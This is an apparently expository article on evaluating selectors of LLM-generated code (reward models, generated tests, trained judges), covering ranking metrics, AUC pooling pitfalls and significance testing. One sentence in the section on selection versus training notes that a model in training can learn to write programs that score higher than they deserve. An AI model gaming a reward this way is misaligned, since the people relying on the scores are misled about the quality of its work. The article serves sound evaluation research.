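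AceCodeRM-7B beat Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B by 9.1 points on HumanEval+, twice UTGen's lead over a Skywork model with the same size and Llama base. The two experiments used different programs and numbers of candidates, so subtracting one lead from the other would not be valid. But if the tests had been compared with a reward model trained on code, UTGen's might well have lost, and CodeRM's lead of 9.8 points could have shrunk considerably.

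Part of AceCodeRM-7B's advantage comes from its base model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which had seen far more code than Llama 3.1. When Zeng and colleagues trained a reward model in the same way from Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 59.1% on HumanEval+, below Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B's 61.6%. Its average over the nine sets of results was 41.6%, only half a point above Skywork's. For these programs, the base model made more difference than changing the training data from general preferences to pairs of programs.

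When a reward model and a test writer are built on different base models, a gap in their performance may come from the base models rather than the methods. In UTGen's experiment with Qwen's programs, the test writer was a Qwen coding model and the reward model was based on Llama. The experiment with Llama's programs is a fairer comparison because the test writer and the reward model were both based on Llama models of the same size. UTGen's lead on HumanEval+ was almost the same in both experiments, so the difference in base models probably doesn't explain it.

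### CodeScaler and the time spent on selection

*CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares generated tests with a newer reward model trained on code. The model's training pairs come from 24,000 problems with verified tests. The better program in each pair passes every test and the worse one fails at least one, so the data can include the near misses that AceCoder's wide margin excludes. Also counting programs that passed more than 70% of the tests as correct when labeling the training data lowered average Best-of-8 accuracy only slightly, from 42.9% to 42.4%.

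Zhu and colleagues compared CodeScaler, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, with CURE, a method that trains one model to write both programs and tests. A model trained this way, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B, wrote eight programs and eight tests for each task. CURE chose the program that passed the most tests, and CodeScaler chose the one it scored highest. Zhu and colleagues describe the two as comparable in accuracy over four benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, they report 43.6% for CURE and, in a separate analysis, 41.3% for CodeScaler. If both figures come from the same programs, choosing by tests was about two percentage points more accurate on that benchmark.

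CodeScaler was about ten times as fast as CURE. On 467 problems from the competition site Codeforces, using one A100 processor, CURE took 979 seconds to write tests and 517 seconds to run programs on them, or 3.20 seconds per problem. CodeScaler took 146 seconds to score the programs, or 0.31 seconds per problem.

These times don't include the time spent writing the eight programs, which both selectors need. If that took 10 seconds per task, the total would be 13.2 seconds with CURE and 10.3 with CodeScaler, so CodeScaler would save about 22%. The tenfold difference matters most to someone who already has the programs or can write them very quickly.

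The results also show how quickly a baseline can become outdated. A newer general-purpose Skywork model, based on Qwen3, averaged 41.2% as a selector in this study, slightly more than AceCodeRM-7B's 40.5%. Zhu and colleagues give two averages for the 8-billion-parameter CodeScaler, 42.9% and 44.2%, so its lead over Skywork was either 1.7 or 3.0 points. The lead was smaller on programs that Qwen3-8B wrote in five programming languages. CodeScaler solved at most about three more of the 164 tasks in each language, and the two tied in JavaScript.

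### Searching for inputs that separate programs

Ma and colleagues tested selectors on five sets of competition problems. Their *agentic verifier* is a language model that runs two candidates and repeatedly revises its inputs to try to find one that makes their outputs differ. The selector then runs every candidate on the inputs found. For each input, every program that gave the most common output gets a vote, and the selector returns the program with the most votes.

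The programs came from two Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The table gives the average gain over random choice across both models and all five benchmarks, with equal weight for each of the ten combinations.

| Selector | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose reward model | +0.4 points | −1.3 points |
| CodeT | +4.5 points | +5.0 points |
| CodeRM's method | +4.5 points | +4.3 points |
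| Votes on random inputs | +5.7 points | +5.9 points |
| Votes on the agentic verifier's inputs | +7.8 points | +9.5 points |

The reward model was a Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, while the other methods could use 512 tests or inputs per task, written by a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table therefore doesn't show how a strong reward model trained on code would have done. Adding candidates made this reward model worse than random choice on average, while the agentic verifier benefited from them.

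The comparison between the test-based selectors is more informative, although 512 inputs take more computation for some selectors than for others. A short program can produce many random inputs, but the agentic verifier needs a separate session for each input, with several rounds of reasoning and running code. Fewer inputs would have given most of its gain. For the larger model's programs, 64 inputs per task gave 82.4% on LiveCodeBench and 47.3% on OJBench, a set of hard contest problems, while 512 inputs gave 82.9% and 48.6%.

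Most of the verifier's advantage came from its training rather than from the agentic procedure. An untrained 30-billion-parameter model that followed the same procedure with 64 inputs per task reached 78.8% accuracy on LiveCodeBench and 43.3% on OJBench, nearly the same as voting on 512 random inputs (78.9% and 44.2%).

The verifier's largest gain, 13.2 points, also calls for caution because it came from the one benchmark of the five that Ma and colleagues built themselves. They assembled 64 Codeforces problems and generated the judging tests with the procedure they had used for some of the verifier's training data. The verifier's inputs and the judging tests may therefore tend to expose the same kinds of error, so the four existing benchmarks are better evidence.

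### A trained judge, GPT-5's tests and a hybrid

A selector can also read a program and reason about it in writing before giving a verdict. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge, with 4 billion parameters, for Verilog, a language for designing digital circuits. The judge decides three times whether a program meets the specification, and the program's score is the share of "yes" verdicts.

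The researchers compared this judge with CodeT, which used tests written by GPT-5, and with a hybrid that combines the judge with a separate set of generated tests. Every selector chose from the same ten candidates per task, and nine models supplied the candidates. The first two columns average over the nine models, and the last three show individual models' results on VerilogEval-v2.

| Selector | VerilogEval-v2, average | ResBench, average | GPT-5's programs | GLM-4.6's programs | OpenCoder-8B's programs |
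|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 54.0% | 53.2% | 85.9% | 76.3% | 31.4% |
| CodeT with GPT-5's tests | 59.2% | 63.3% | 78.2% | 85.9% | 39.1% |
| Trained judge | 62.8% | 63.1% | 82.1% | 80.1% | 47.4% |
| Hybrid | 65.1% | 68.3% | 84.0% | 81.4% | 50.0% |
| Pass@10 | 71.3% | 77.8% | 92.3% | 92.9% | 56.4% |

On VerilogEval-v2, which has 156 tasks, the judge beat GPT-5's tests at choosing among programs from eight of the nine models. On ResBench, which has 56 tasks, it won for three models, lost for five and tied for one. On VerilogEval-v2, the tests led by 5.8 points with GLM-4.6's programs, but the judge led by 8.3 points with OpenCoder's, so a study that used only one model's programs could have found either method ahead. No selector matched greedy decoding with GPT-5's own programs on VerilogEval-v2.

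The small judge did well because of its training. Without that training, the same model averaged 56.1% on VerilogEval-v2, below GPT-5's tests. Some of the tests also failed to compile, which is less common in Python. Only 59% of the test programs that GPT-5 wrote for ResBench compiled, compared with 93% for VerilogEval-v2. The results show that a trained judge can compete with tests from a much larger model, but not that it would do so on HumanEval+.

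The hybrid had the best average on both benchmarks. It groups candidates as CodeT does, then gives each group the score

0.6 × share of tests passed + 0.4 × highest judge score in the group

The hybrid picks the group with the highest total and returns the program in it that the judge ranks highest. The researchers chose the weighting after trying several values, apparently on the same benchmarks, so the hybrid's lead may be slightly overstated.

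A hybrid that used the generated tests as a strict filter would probably have done much worse, because the tests rejected almost half of the correct programs, although they accepted only 7% to 13% of the wrong ones. With the hybrid score, a program that fails some tests can still be chosen if the judge rates it highly.

Yang and colleagues also tried showing the test results to the judge before it gave its verdict. Average accuracy fell from 65.1% to 60.6% on VerilogEval-v2 and from 68.3% to 63.7% on ResBench. The judge tended to approve programs that had passed and reject programs that had failed because of a faulty test. Its verdicts then added little to the test results, whereas verdicts made without seeing the results could correct some of the tests' mistakes. The researchers changed only the prompt, so a judge trained to question unreliable tests might do better.

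### Selecting programs and training a model

A reward model can also help train the model that writes the programs. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each program, and the writing model is updated to produce high-scoring programs more often. Researchers usually evaluate the trained model on single programs, without selecting among several. Its accuracy shows how useful the scores were for training, not how well the reward model would choose from a fixed set of candidates.

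The order of reward models by accuracy can differ between choosing among sampled programs and training a model. The table gives averages from Zhu and colleagues over the same four benchmarks. The middle column shows Best-of-8 accuracy, and the last shows the accuracy of single programs from Qwen3-8B-Base after training with each reward model.

| Reward model | Selection | Training |
|---|---|---|
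| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 41.2% | 29.3% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 40.5% | 33.2% |
| CodeScaler, 1.7 billion | 38.2% | 35.4% |
| CodeScaler, 4 billion | 39.8% | 37.2% |
| CodeScaler, 8 billion | 44.2% | 38.6% |

Skywork was the second-best selector of the five but the worst for training. The smallest CodeScaler model was the worst selector, yet it was better for training than either Skywork or AceCodeRM-7B. Part of CodeScaler's advantage in training came from extra rules, such as scoring any program with invalid syntax as zero. With those rules, Skywork's training result rose from 29.3% to 32.0%.

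One likely reason for the difference is that a model in training can find programs that score higher than they deserve and learn to write more of them, whereas a selector can pick such programs only if they are already in the pool.

AceCoder's results show a similar contrast between selection and training with a single reward model. Programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with greedy decoding averaged 55.2% over the nine sets of results. Using AceCodeRM-7B to select among sampled programs raised the average to 57.8%, but using it to train the Qwen model raised the average only to 55.3%. Training with test results as the reward gave 55.9%.

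The difference between the two rewards was larger when training started from the version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had not been instruction-tuned. The average rose from 44.4% to 49.1% with the reward model and to 52.3% with tests. Tests were the better reward here, but the result does not show which would be the better selector.

In *CodeRM-NT*, Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026) compared a reward model, also called CodeRM-NT, with generated tests for training. The reward model learns to estimate correctness from scores that a language model helped to produce, so its training needs no unit tests. For five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, training with CodeRM-NT gave average scores 0.1 to 1.0 points higher than training with generated tests. On HumanEval+, the difference ranged from −1.8 to +1.8 points, or up to three tasks in either direction. These results are for training, so an evaluator choosing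 a selector would still have to test CodeRM-NT on a fixed pool of programs.

### Rules for a matched comparison

A fair comparison requires every selector to choose from the same saved candidates, so results from separate studies are not a substitute. With programs from Llama 3 8B on HumanEval+, CodeRM gained 18.4 points over random choice, and UTGen gained 10.7 over one sampled program. CodeRM might have gained more because it wrote better tests, or because it used up to 100 tests per task, while UTGen used at most 30 and chose from only ten candidates. The two studies also used different sets of tasks.

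The evaluator should save the scores as well, because some selectors do not always give the same program the same score. Yang and colleagues found that the judge gave different scores to identical correct programs in 5% of pairs on VerilogEval-v2 and 16% on ResBench. A single run shows only one of the possible results, so the evaluator should repeat the scoring and average the accuracies.

**Match the computation or show a cost curve.** For N programs and M tests, Zhu and colleagues break down the time per task as follows:

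time with tests = N × time to write a program + M × time to write a test + N × M × time to run a test

time with a reward model = N × time to write a program + N × time to score a program

Running M tests on each of N programs takes N × M runs. Eight programs and eight tests require 64 runs, but 64 programs and 512 inputs require 32,768. The time to write the tests doesn't depend on N if every program is run on the same tests. With UTGen, writing time does depend on N, because each program gets its own tests.

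The time that a reward model saves could be used to generate more candidates. Suppose that each program takes half a second to write and that selection takes as long as in the CodeScaler study. Writing eight programs and choosing one with CURE then takes 4 + 3.2 = 7.2 seconds. With CodeScaler, each program takes about 0.54 seconds to write and score, so it could choose from 13 programs in the same time. A fair comparison would therefore give CURE eight candidates and CodeScaler 13.

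One large saved pool is enough for these comparisons. The evaluator plots each selector's accuracy at several values of k against the total compute it uses. For test-based selectors, the evaluator should also vary the number of tests, since a few good tests may be a better use of compute than many more candidates. If the curves cross, the better selector depends on how much compute the user has.

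A fair comparison uses the strongest available baselines of each kind. For reward models, these include one trained on code and a recent general-purpose one, since either may be stronger. For tests, they include a trained test writer and a large model not trained to write tests. It also helps to check that each baseline beats random choice on the same pool of programs. If a reward model doesn't, outperforming it is weak evidence about reward models in general.

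To find out why one selector beats another, the evaluator also needs to compare versions that differ in only one respect. Comparing a reward model and a test writer built from the same base model shows whether the base explains the result. Adding an untrained version of the test writer separates the effect of training from the effect of running programs. In Prasad and colleagues' experiments, training added 1.6 to 2.7 points to the accuracy of targeted tests. In every setting, this was more than a third of the lead that UTGen, the trained test writer, had over the reward model.

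**The comparison should use programs from several models**, including weak and strong ones and at least one that played no part in the selector's training. In the CodeScaler study, the model that wrote the programs for the comparison with CURE also wrote CURE's tests. In the Verilog study, programs from Seed-Coder, one of the nine models, also appeared in the judge's training data. Neither choice invalidates the results, but both could give one selector an advantage that disappears with other programs. The report should give the result for each model, because an average can hide cases such as GPT-5's, where selection was worse than greedy decoding.

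**The comparison should include a hybrid as a third entry and count all the computation it uses.** Because a hybrid needs both tests and scores, it should also be compared with single selectors given the same extra computation. Yang and colleagues' results provide a partial check. Raising the number of verdicts from one to three improved the judge's average by 0.9 points on VerilogEval-v2 and 0.4 on ResBench, and adding tests improved it by a further 2.3 and 5.2 points. Extra computation alone therefore probably doesn't explain the hybrid's lead, although the researchers did not measure how much computation each step used.

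## Ranking scores on fixed sets of programs

Measuring a pass-rate gain takes a large pool of sampled programs for every task. Researchers can compare selectors with fewer programs by preparing one short list per task, with known test results for each program, and scoring how well each selector orders the list. They can also publish the lists, so selectors from different studies can rank the same programs. But the selector with the best ranking score may not produce the largest pass-rate gain.

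### Scoring a list by hand

Suppose a list contains five programs. A reward model scores each program, and another selector counts how many of ten generated tests each one passes.

| Program | Judging tests passed | Reward model's score | Score rescaled to 0–1 | Generated tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 4 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Q | 75% | 1 | 0.25 | 9 |
| R | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 5 |
| S | 25% | 0 | 0.00 | 2 |
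| T | 0% | 3 | 0.75 | 0 |

Researchers use several measures to score such an ordering:

- *Top-1 accuracy* is the share of lists on which the selector ranks the best program first, and *bottom-1 accuracy* is the share on which it ranks the worst program last.
- *Spearman's ρ* compares each program's rank with its true rank. Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between the two ranks and n is the number of programs.
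- *Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the number of pairs. Like ρ, it runs from −1 for a reversed list to 1 for a perfect one.
- *AUC*, short for area under the ROC curve, is the measure that ACES applies to tests. Here it is the chance that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one, with ties again counted as half. Random scores give 0.5.
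- *Mean absolute error* is the average difference between the estimated and the true share of tests passed. A reward model's scores have no fixed scale, so evaluators first rescale them to run from 0 to 1 within each list.

The reward model's order is P, T, R, Q, S. The rank differences for P through T are 0, 2, 0, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30. The generated tests only swap P and Q, which gives ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.90.

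| Selector | Top-1 | Bottom-1 | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | AUC | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Generated tests | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The generated tests do better on four of the six measures, but a user would get a wrong program from them and a correct one from the reward model. If P had tied with Q by also passing nine generated tests, the tests would get half credit for top-1 accuracy and an AUC of 0.875.

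### HE-R+ and MBPP-R+

Ficek and colleagues turned HumanEval and MBPP into ranking benchmarks called HE-R and MBPP-R, and made HE-R+ and MBPP-R+ from the versions with more tests. To get programs to rank, they used one prompt to ask GPT-4o for a correct solution and another to ask for a "somewhat incorrect" one, suggesting errors such as ignoring the last element of a list or not handling negative numbers.

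The researchers ran the programs on the benchmark's tests and removed those that failed completely because of syntax errors or crashes. If several programs passed the same share of tests, they kept the fastest. For each task in HE-R+ and MBPP-R+, they then chose five programs spread as evenly as possible, ideally passing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the tests. The reference solution always ranked first. When GPT-4o's programs were not varied enough, the researchers added programs by hand, 10 to HE-R+ and 15 to MBPP-R+. HE-R and MBPP-R use the original tests and have shorter lists, because fewer tests allow fewer different shares. HE-R averages 4.5 programs per task. MBPP-R averages 3.3, since each task has three tests and therefore only four possible shares.

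The table shows some of the results. Each test-writing model wrote ten tests per task. Ranking the programs at random would give a top-1 accuracy of 20%.

| Selector | MBPP-R+ top-1 | MBPP-R+ bottom-1 | MBPP-R+ Spearman's ρ | HE-R+ top-1 | HE-R+ bottom-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.1% | 68.3% | 0.63 | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 70.9% | 40.5% | 0.52 | 68.3% | 62.8% |
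| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68.5% | 73.9% | 0.72 | 79.1% | 80.7% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 74.9% | 39.2% | 0.57 | 77.4% | 53.5% |
| Tests by o3-mini | 79.9% | 80.1% | 0.78 | 88.2% | 84.0% |

On MBPP-R+, AceCodeRM-32B scores 6.4 points higher than tests written by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on top-1 accuracy but 34.7 points lower on bottom-1 accuracy. Tests written by o3-mini, a reasoning model, do best on every measure. Top-1 accuracy matters most for selection, and how reward models and tests rank on it depends on the benchmark. AceCodeRM-7B was trained from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, so the first two rows compare a reward model and a test writer with the same base model. The reward model is 10.8 points ahead on MBPP-R+ and 2.9 points behind on HE-R+.

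Using more tests narrows the gap but doesn't close it. With 25 tests per task instead of ten, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reached 72.5% top-1 accuracy on MBPP-R+. The strength of the judging tests also matters. On MBPP-R, which uses the base tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's tests scored 76.5%, slightly ahead of AceCodeRM-32B at 75.8%. MBPP-R also has different lists and many more tasks, which may have affected the result too.

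Ficek and colleagues suggest that reward models may rank the worst programs poorly because a wrong program can still have merits. AceCoder's training data may contribute, since Zeng and colleagues left out losing programs that passed no tests. This exclusion can't be the main cause, because a general-purpose reward model with 340 billion parameters also reached only 46.0% on MBPP-R+'s bottom-1 measure.

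Mean absolute error separated the selectors less clearly, with 0.26 for AceCodeRM-32B and 0.23 for the 32B model's tests. The rescaling also helps reward models by setting the top score in each list to 1 and the lowest to 0. This suits lists that always contain a correct program and usually a very bad one, but on a real task the best candidate may be wrong.

### How prepared lists differ from real samples

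Evenly spread lists contain few nearly correct programs, which are the hardest to reject. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) built lists that show how much these programs matter. Each list has two to five programs that a single model wrote for a competition problem, and exactly one is correct. The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in the easy lists and 70% to 90% in the hard lists.

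The researchers trained language models to read each list and name the correct program. The best verifier, with 14 billion parameters, was right on 88.0% of the easy lists and 66.8% of the hard ones. Random choice would be right on 32.1% of either kind. The hard lists come from fewer problems, so the problems themselves may explain some of the difference. A typical HE-R+ list has one wrong program that passes about 75% of the tests and three that pass half or fewer, so it is closer to the easy kind.

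Every prepared list also mixes a correct program with wrong ones, so it leaves out tasks where the sampled programs are all correct or all wrong and selection can't change the result. AceCodeRM-7B's top-1 accuracy on HE-R+ is 48 points above random choice, but its gain on HumanEval+ was only 5.3 points when it picked from 64 programs generated by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

These lists can't measure how well selectors that rely on agreement among programs work. Ficek and colleagues kept only one program for each fraction of tests passed, so no two programs in a list behave the same way. CodeT and MBR-Exec would therefore find no group of matching correct programs to choose.

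Another limitation is that GPT-4o wrote nearly all the programs in HE-R+ and MBPP-R+, many of them with deliberate mistakes, which may be easier to notice than accidental ones. The results for Eurus-7B showed that a reward model can rank one model's programs well and another's badly. Which of two reward models ranks better can also depend on which model wrote the programs. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports AUC averaged over five benchmarks, one of which is MBPP+. On answers by Llama 3 8B, InternLM2-7B scored 0.655 and OffsetBias, another reward model, scored 0.583. On answers by Claude 3 Haiku, OffsetBias led by 0.650 to 0.569.

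Finally, the true order of the wrong programs depends on the mix of tests. Suppose one program fails on negative numbers and another on repeated items. If 40 of 100 tests contain negative numbers and 10 contain repeated items, the programs pass 60% and 90% of the tests. If those counts are swapped, so are the pass rates. A user may have no reason to prefer either program, but a selector still scores higher on bottom-1 accuracy, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ for reproducing the order given by one test suite.

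### AUC within a task and across tasks

AUC avoids this problem because it only distinguishes correct programs from wrong ones. If an evaluator calculates it within one task, it also has an exact link to the gain from selection. When a selector chooses between two sampled programs, its choice matters only if one is correct and the other is wrong, so

Best-of-2 − random choice = share of pairs with one correct program × (AUC − ½)

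In the earlier example, the reward model ranked the ten candidates F C C X C F X C X X. By the plus tests, 24 of the 45 pairs contain exactly one correct program. The reward model orders 16 of those 24 correctly, so its AUC is 0.667. The gain of Best-of-2 over random choice is therefore 24/45 × (0.667 − 0.5) = 0.089, which matches the rise in accuracy from 0.40 to 0.49.

The link holds only for two candidates. With all ten, the same reward model always picks the F at the top, so it is never right. AUC weights every pair equally, while selection from many candidates depends on the few highest scores. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) illustrates the difference with two classifiers that have the same AUC. When each may accept at most 10% of the wrong items, one accepts 80% of the correct items and the other only 50%.

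Many studies pool the programs from all tasks before they calculate AUC. This causes a more serious problem, because a selector can get a high AUC just by scoring programs for easy tasks above programs for hard ones. Suppose that an easy task has nine correct programs out of ten and a hard task has one out of ten. A selector that gives every program for the easy task a score of 1 and every program for the hard task a score of 0 can only pick at random within each task. Yet of the 100 pairs of a correct and a wrong program, it orders 81 correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. With each tie counted as half, its pooled AUC is 0.90.

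*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives the general formula:

pooled AUC = λ × AUC within tasks + (1 − λ) × AUC between tasks

Here λ is the share of correct–wrong pairs in which both programs belong to the same task. A score that depends only on the task has a within-task AUC of ½. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) proves that a task's true pass rate gives the highest pooled AUC of any such score, even though it cannot help choose among candidate programs for the same task.

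With many tasks, λ becomes very small. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), which studies how well a model's confidence predicts correct answers, 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions. One confidence measure had a pooled AUC of 0.799 but ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in only 58.3% of pairs from the same question.

The same concern applies to code. In *MemReward*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether answers in mathematics, general knowledge and programming were correct. Its AUC was 0.917 across all datasets, but 0.832 on MBPP+ and 0.721 on HumanEval+. On held-out programming tasks, the network classified 73.1% of the programs correctly. A simpler predictor that used only the task text, and so gave all candidates for a task the same verdict, classified 68.3% correctly.

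Accuracy can also mislead if the evaluator sets the cut-off badly. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) tests reward models on 150 programs written for LiveCodeBench tasks and accepts each program that scores above the median. If only 30 of the 150 were correct, even a perfect reward model would have an accuracy of 70%, because the cut-off would accept 45 wrong programs along with the 30 correct ones.

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models for software repair and shows how far pooled AUC and selection can diverge. The study collected 32 attempts by the model Qwen3-Coder-Flash at each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and calculated AUC over all 16,000 attempts together. A single attempt succeeded 51.6% of the time.

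| Reward model | Pooled AUC | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 53.2% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 51.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 62.0% |

SWE-RM and SWE-Gym differ by only 0.007 in AUC, but selecting with SWE-RM gained 10.4 points over a single attempt, while selecting with SWE-Gym gained nothing. DeepSWE had the lowest AUC and still selected better than SWE-Gym. The figures don't show how much of this mismatch comes from pooling scores across issues and how much from errors among the highest scores. Reporting AUC within each issue could separate the two.

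### Human votes instead of tests

Another kind of fixed set uses human preferences instead of test results. *BIGCODEARENA* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collected votes on a website where people gave a request to two anonymous models, tried both programs and voted for the better one. About 4,700 of these votes form the benchmark BigCodeReward. A judging model predicts whether the voter preferred program A, preferred program B or called it a tie, and its score is the share of votes it predicts correctly.

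Zhuo and colleagues tested each judge with the code alone and then with the results of running it, such as error messages and screenshots. Adding the results raised accuracy from 58.7% to 66.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 54.6% to 63.8% for GPT-4o. It lowered accuracy from 57.3% to 46.8% for InternVL3-78B, so some judges apparently could not use the extra material well.

These scores suit products such as web pages and games, where appearance matters and no test suite could determine which version is better. They are weak evidence of pass rates, because a voter may prefer an incorrect program that looks better, and because the benchmark treats "both bad" as a tie, so two broken programs count the same as two equally good ones.

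### Checking the scores against selection and training

The *Aletheia* study directly tested whether ranking scores predict selection results. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems, and 21 verifiers each chose one program per problem. Their accuracy ranged from 16.6% to 24.8%, compared with 15.6% for random choice and a ceiling of 26.2%.

Many of the verifiers had selection results too close to tell apart, so Venkatkrishna and colleagues looked at pairs whose results differed by more than chance would explain. For each pair, they checked whether each ranking score put the better verifier first. They compared their own two measures with RM-Bench, a general benchmark for reward models, and Themis-CodeRewardBench, which covers several aspects of code quality.

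| Ranking score | Right on 37 pairs (5% significance level) | Right on 25 pairs (1% level) |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, top-1 accuracy | 35 | 25 |
| Aletheia, Kendall's τ | 37 | 25 |
| RM-Bench | 34 | 24 |
| Themis-CodeRewardBench | 29 | 20 |

This is good evidence that ranking scores can identify clearly better selectors of the same type, but the conditions were favourable. The verifiers were all variants of one approach, trained on lists like those in the benchmark, and the model that wrote the 16 programs had also written some of the lists. The experiment included no generated tests, so it doesn't show that a ranking score could correctly order a reward model and a test-based selector.

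Venkatkrishna and colleagues meant top-1 accuracy to indicate how well a verifier selects programs, and Kendall's τ to indicate its value for training. But τ predicted selection at least as well as top-1 accuracy did, although the difference was small, at two pairs. They did not train any program-writing models with the verifiers, so they did not test the link between τ and training.

Their results also show that a ranking score can depend on how invalid answers are handled. One small verifier gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time. Top-1 accuracy counts an unreadable verdict as wrong, so this verifier scored 23.4% on the hard lists, well below random choice. τ excludes unreadable verdicts, and by that measure the same verifier scored highest among those of its size.

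*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark that tests reward models on many subjects, also found that its accuracy scores were a useful guide to best-of-N selection. A high score was necessary but not sufficient for good results in training, which also depended on how well the reward model suited the training set-up.

Selection results also don't reliably predict how well a reward model will work in training. Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training with one progressed steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. The successful model had an AUC 0.095 higher and was about three times better *calibrated*, meaning that its scores were closer to the actual chance of success. Because the models differed in both AUC and calibration, the comparison can't show which mattered more.

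Calibration does not affect which candidate a reward model picks. Halving every score turns 0.9 into 0.45 but leaves the order unchanged. The size of a score can, however, determine how strongly training pushes the program-writing model towards an attempt, so scores that are too high or too low can do harm even when the order is right.

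## How large a difference must be to count

HumanEval+ has 164 tasks, so solving one more task raises a selector's score by 0.61 points. On MBPP+, which has 378 tasks, one more adds 0.26 points. Many published differences between selectors amount to only a few tasks, and another equally suitable set of tasks might have reversed them.

### The error in a single pass rate

The *standard error* of a pass rate is the typical amount by which it would vary if the evaluator repeated the measurement with new tasks of the same kind. If a selector passes a share p of n tasks,

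standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 80% on 164 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 164) = 0.031, or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about 74% to 86%. The same score on MBPP+ has a standard error of 2.1 points and an interval of about 4 points each way. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing the standard error next to every score.

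The formula treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger population. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that the error from sampling tasks doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the tasks in the benchmark. It does matter to users of a selector, because they have other tasks. The interval doesn't cover the risk that those tasks are of a different kind from short Python functions.

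Averaging best-of-k accuracy over many draws gives each task a fractional score instead of a pass or a fail. The binomial formula for the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), then overstates the error, so the evaluator should instead divide the standard deviation of the task scores by √n, where n is the number of tasks.

### Comparing two selectors task by task

If two selectors each scored about 80% on separate sets of 164 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(3.1² + 3.1²) = 4.4 points, and a lead would have to exceed 8.7 points to be significant at the 5% level. Testing both selectors on the same tasks removes much of this error, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Giving them the same candidate programs removes more, because both selectors fail when the pool contains no correct program, which leaves the difference unchanged.

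Suppose that selectors A and B each pick one program per task from the same candidates:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 125 | 12 |
| A wrong | 6 | 21 |

A scores 83.5% and B 79.9%, a lead of 3.7 points. Only the 18 tasks that exactly one selector gets right help show which is better, and A is right on 12 of them. The *exact McNemar test* treats each of these tasks as a fair coin toss, as if the selectors were equally good. The chance of 12 or more heads in 18 tosses is 0.119. Doubling it, because B could just as easily have been ahead, gives a p-value of 0.24. Two equally good selectors would therefore produce a split at least this uneven about a quarter of the time.

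If A alone had been right on six tasks and B alone on none, the lead would still be 3.7 points, but the p-value would be 0.03. The lead needed for significance depends on how many tasks the selectors disagree on:

| Tasks with different results | Least uneven significant split | Lead on HumanEval+ | Lead on MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 to 0 | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 4.9 points | 2.1 points |
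| 18 | 14 to 4 | 6.1 points | 2.6 points |
| 30 | 21 to 9 | 7.3 points | 3.2 points |

A lead of fewer than six tasks cannot be significant in this test. When choosing among Llama's programs, UTGen leads the Skywork reward model by about seven HumanEval+ tasks. That lead would be significant only if the two selectors' results differed on nine tasks or fewer.

The website *Eval-Arena* lists the results of similar tests on thousands of pairs of language models. On HumanEval+, the smallest significant difference was 6.7 points and the largest non-significant one was 9.8. On MBPP+, the figures were 4.2 and 5.6 points. Two selectors choosing from the same candidates probably disagree on fewer tasks than two models that write their own programs, so a smaller lead between selectors may be significant.

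A confidence interval for the difference is more informative than the p-value alone. If a and b are the shares of tasks on which only A or only B is right,

standard error of the difference = √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

In the example this is 2.6 points, so the interval runs from −1.4 to +8.7 points. A could be slightly worse than B or much better, so reporting that the two perform equally well would be a mistake.

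### Resampling the tasks

The *bootstrap* gives an interval for almost any measure without a special formula. The evaluator saves every selector's result on every task and then:

1. draws 164 tasks at random from the 164, putting each one back, so that some appear twice and others not at all
2. recalculates the measure, such as the difference in Best-of-k accuracy, on the drawn tasks
3. repeats this 10,000 times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as a 95% interval.

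Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, where the formulas work just as well. It is more useful for the share of headroom recovered, which is a ratio of two differences. In each resample, the accuracy of random choice, the selector's accuracy and pass@k must all be recalculated from the same drawn tasks.

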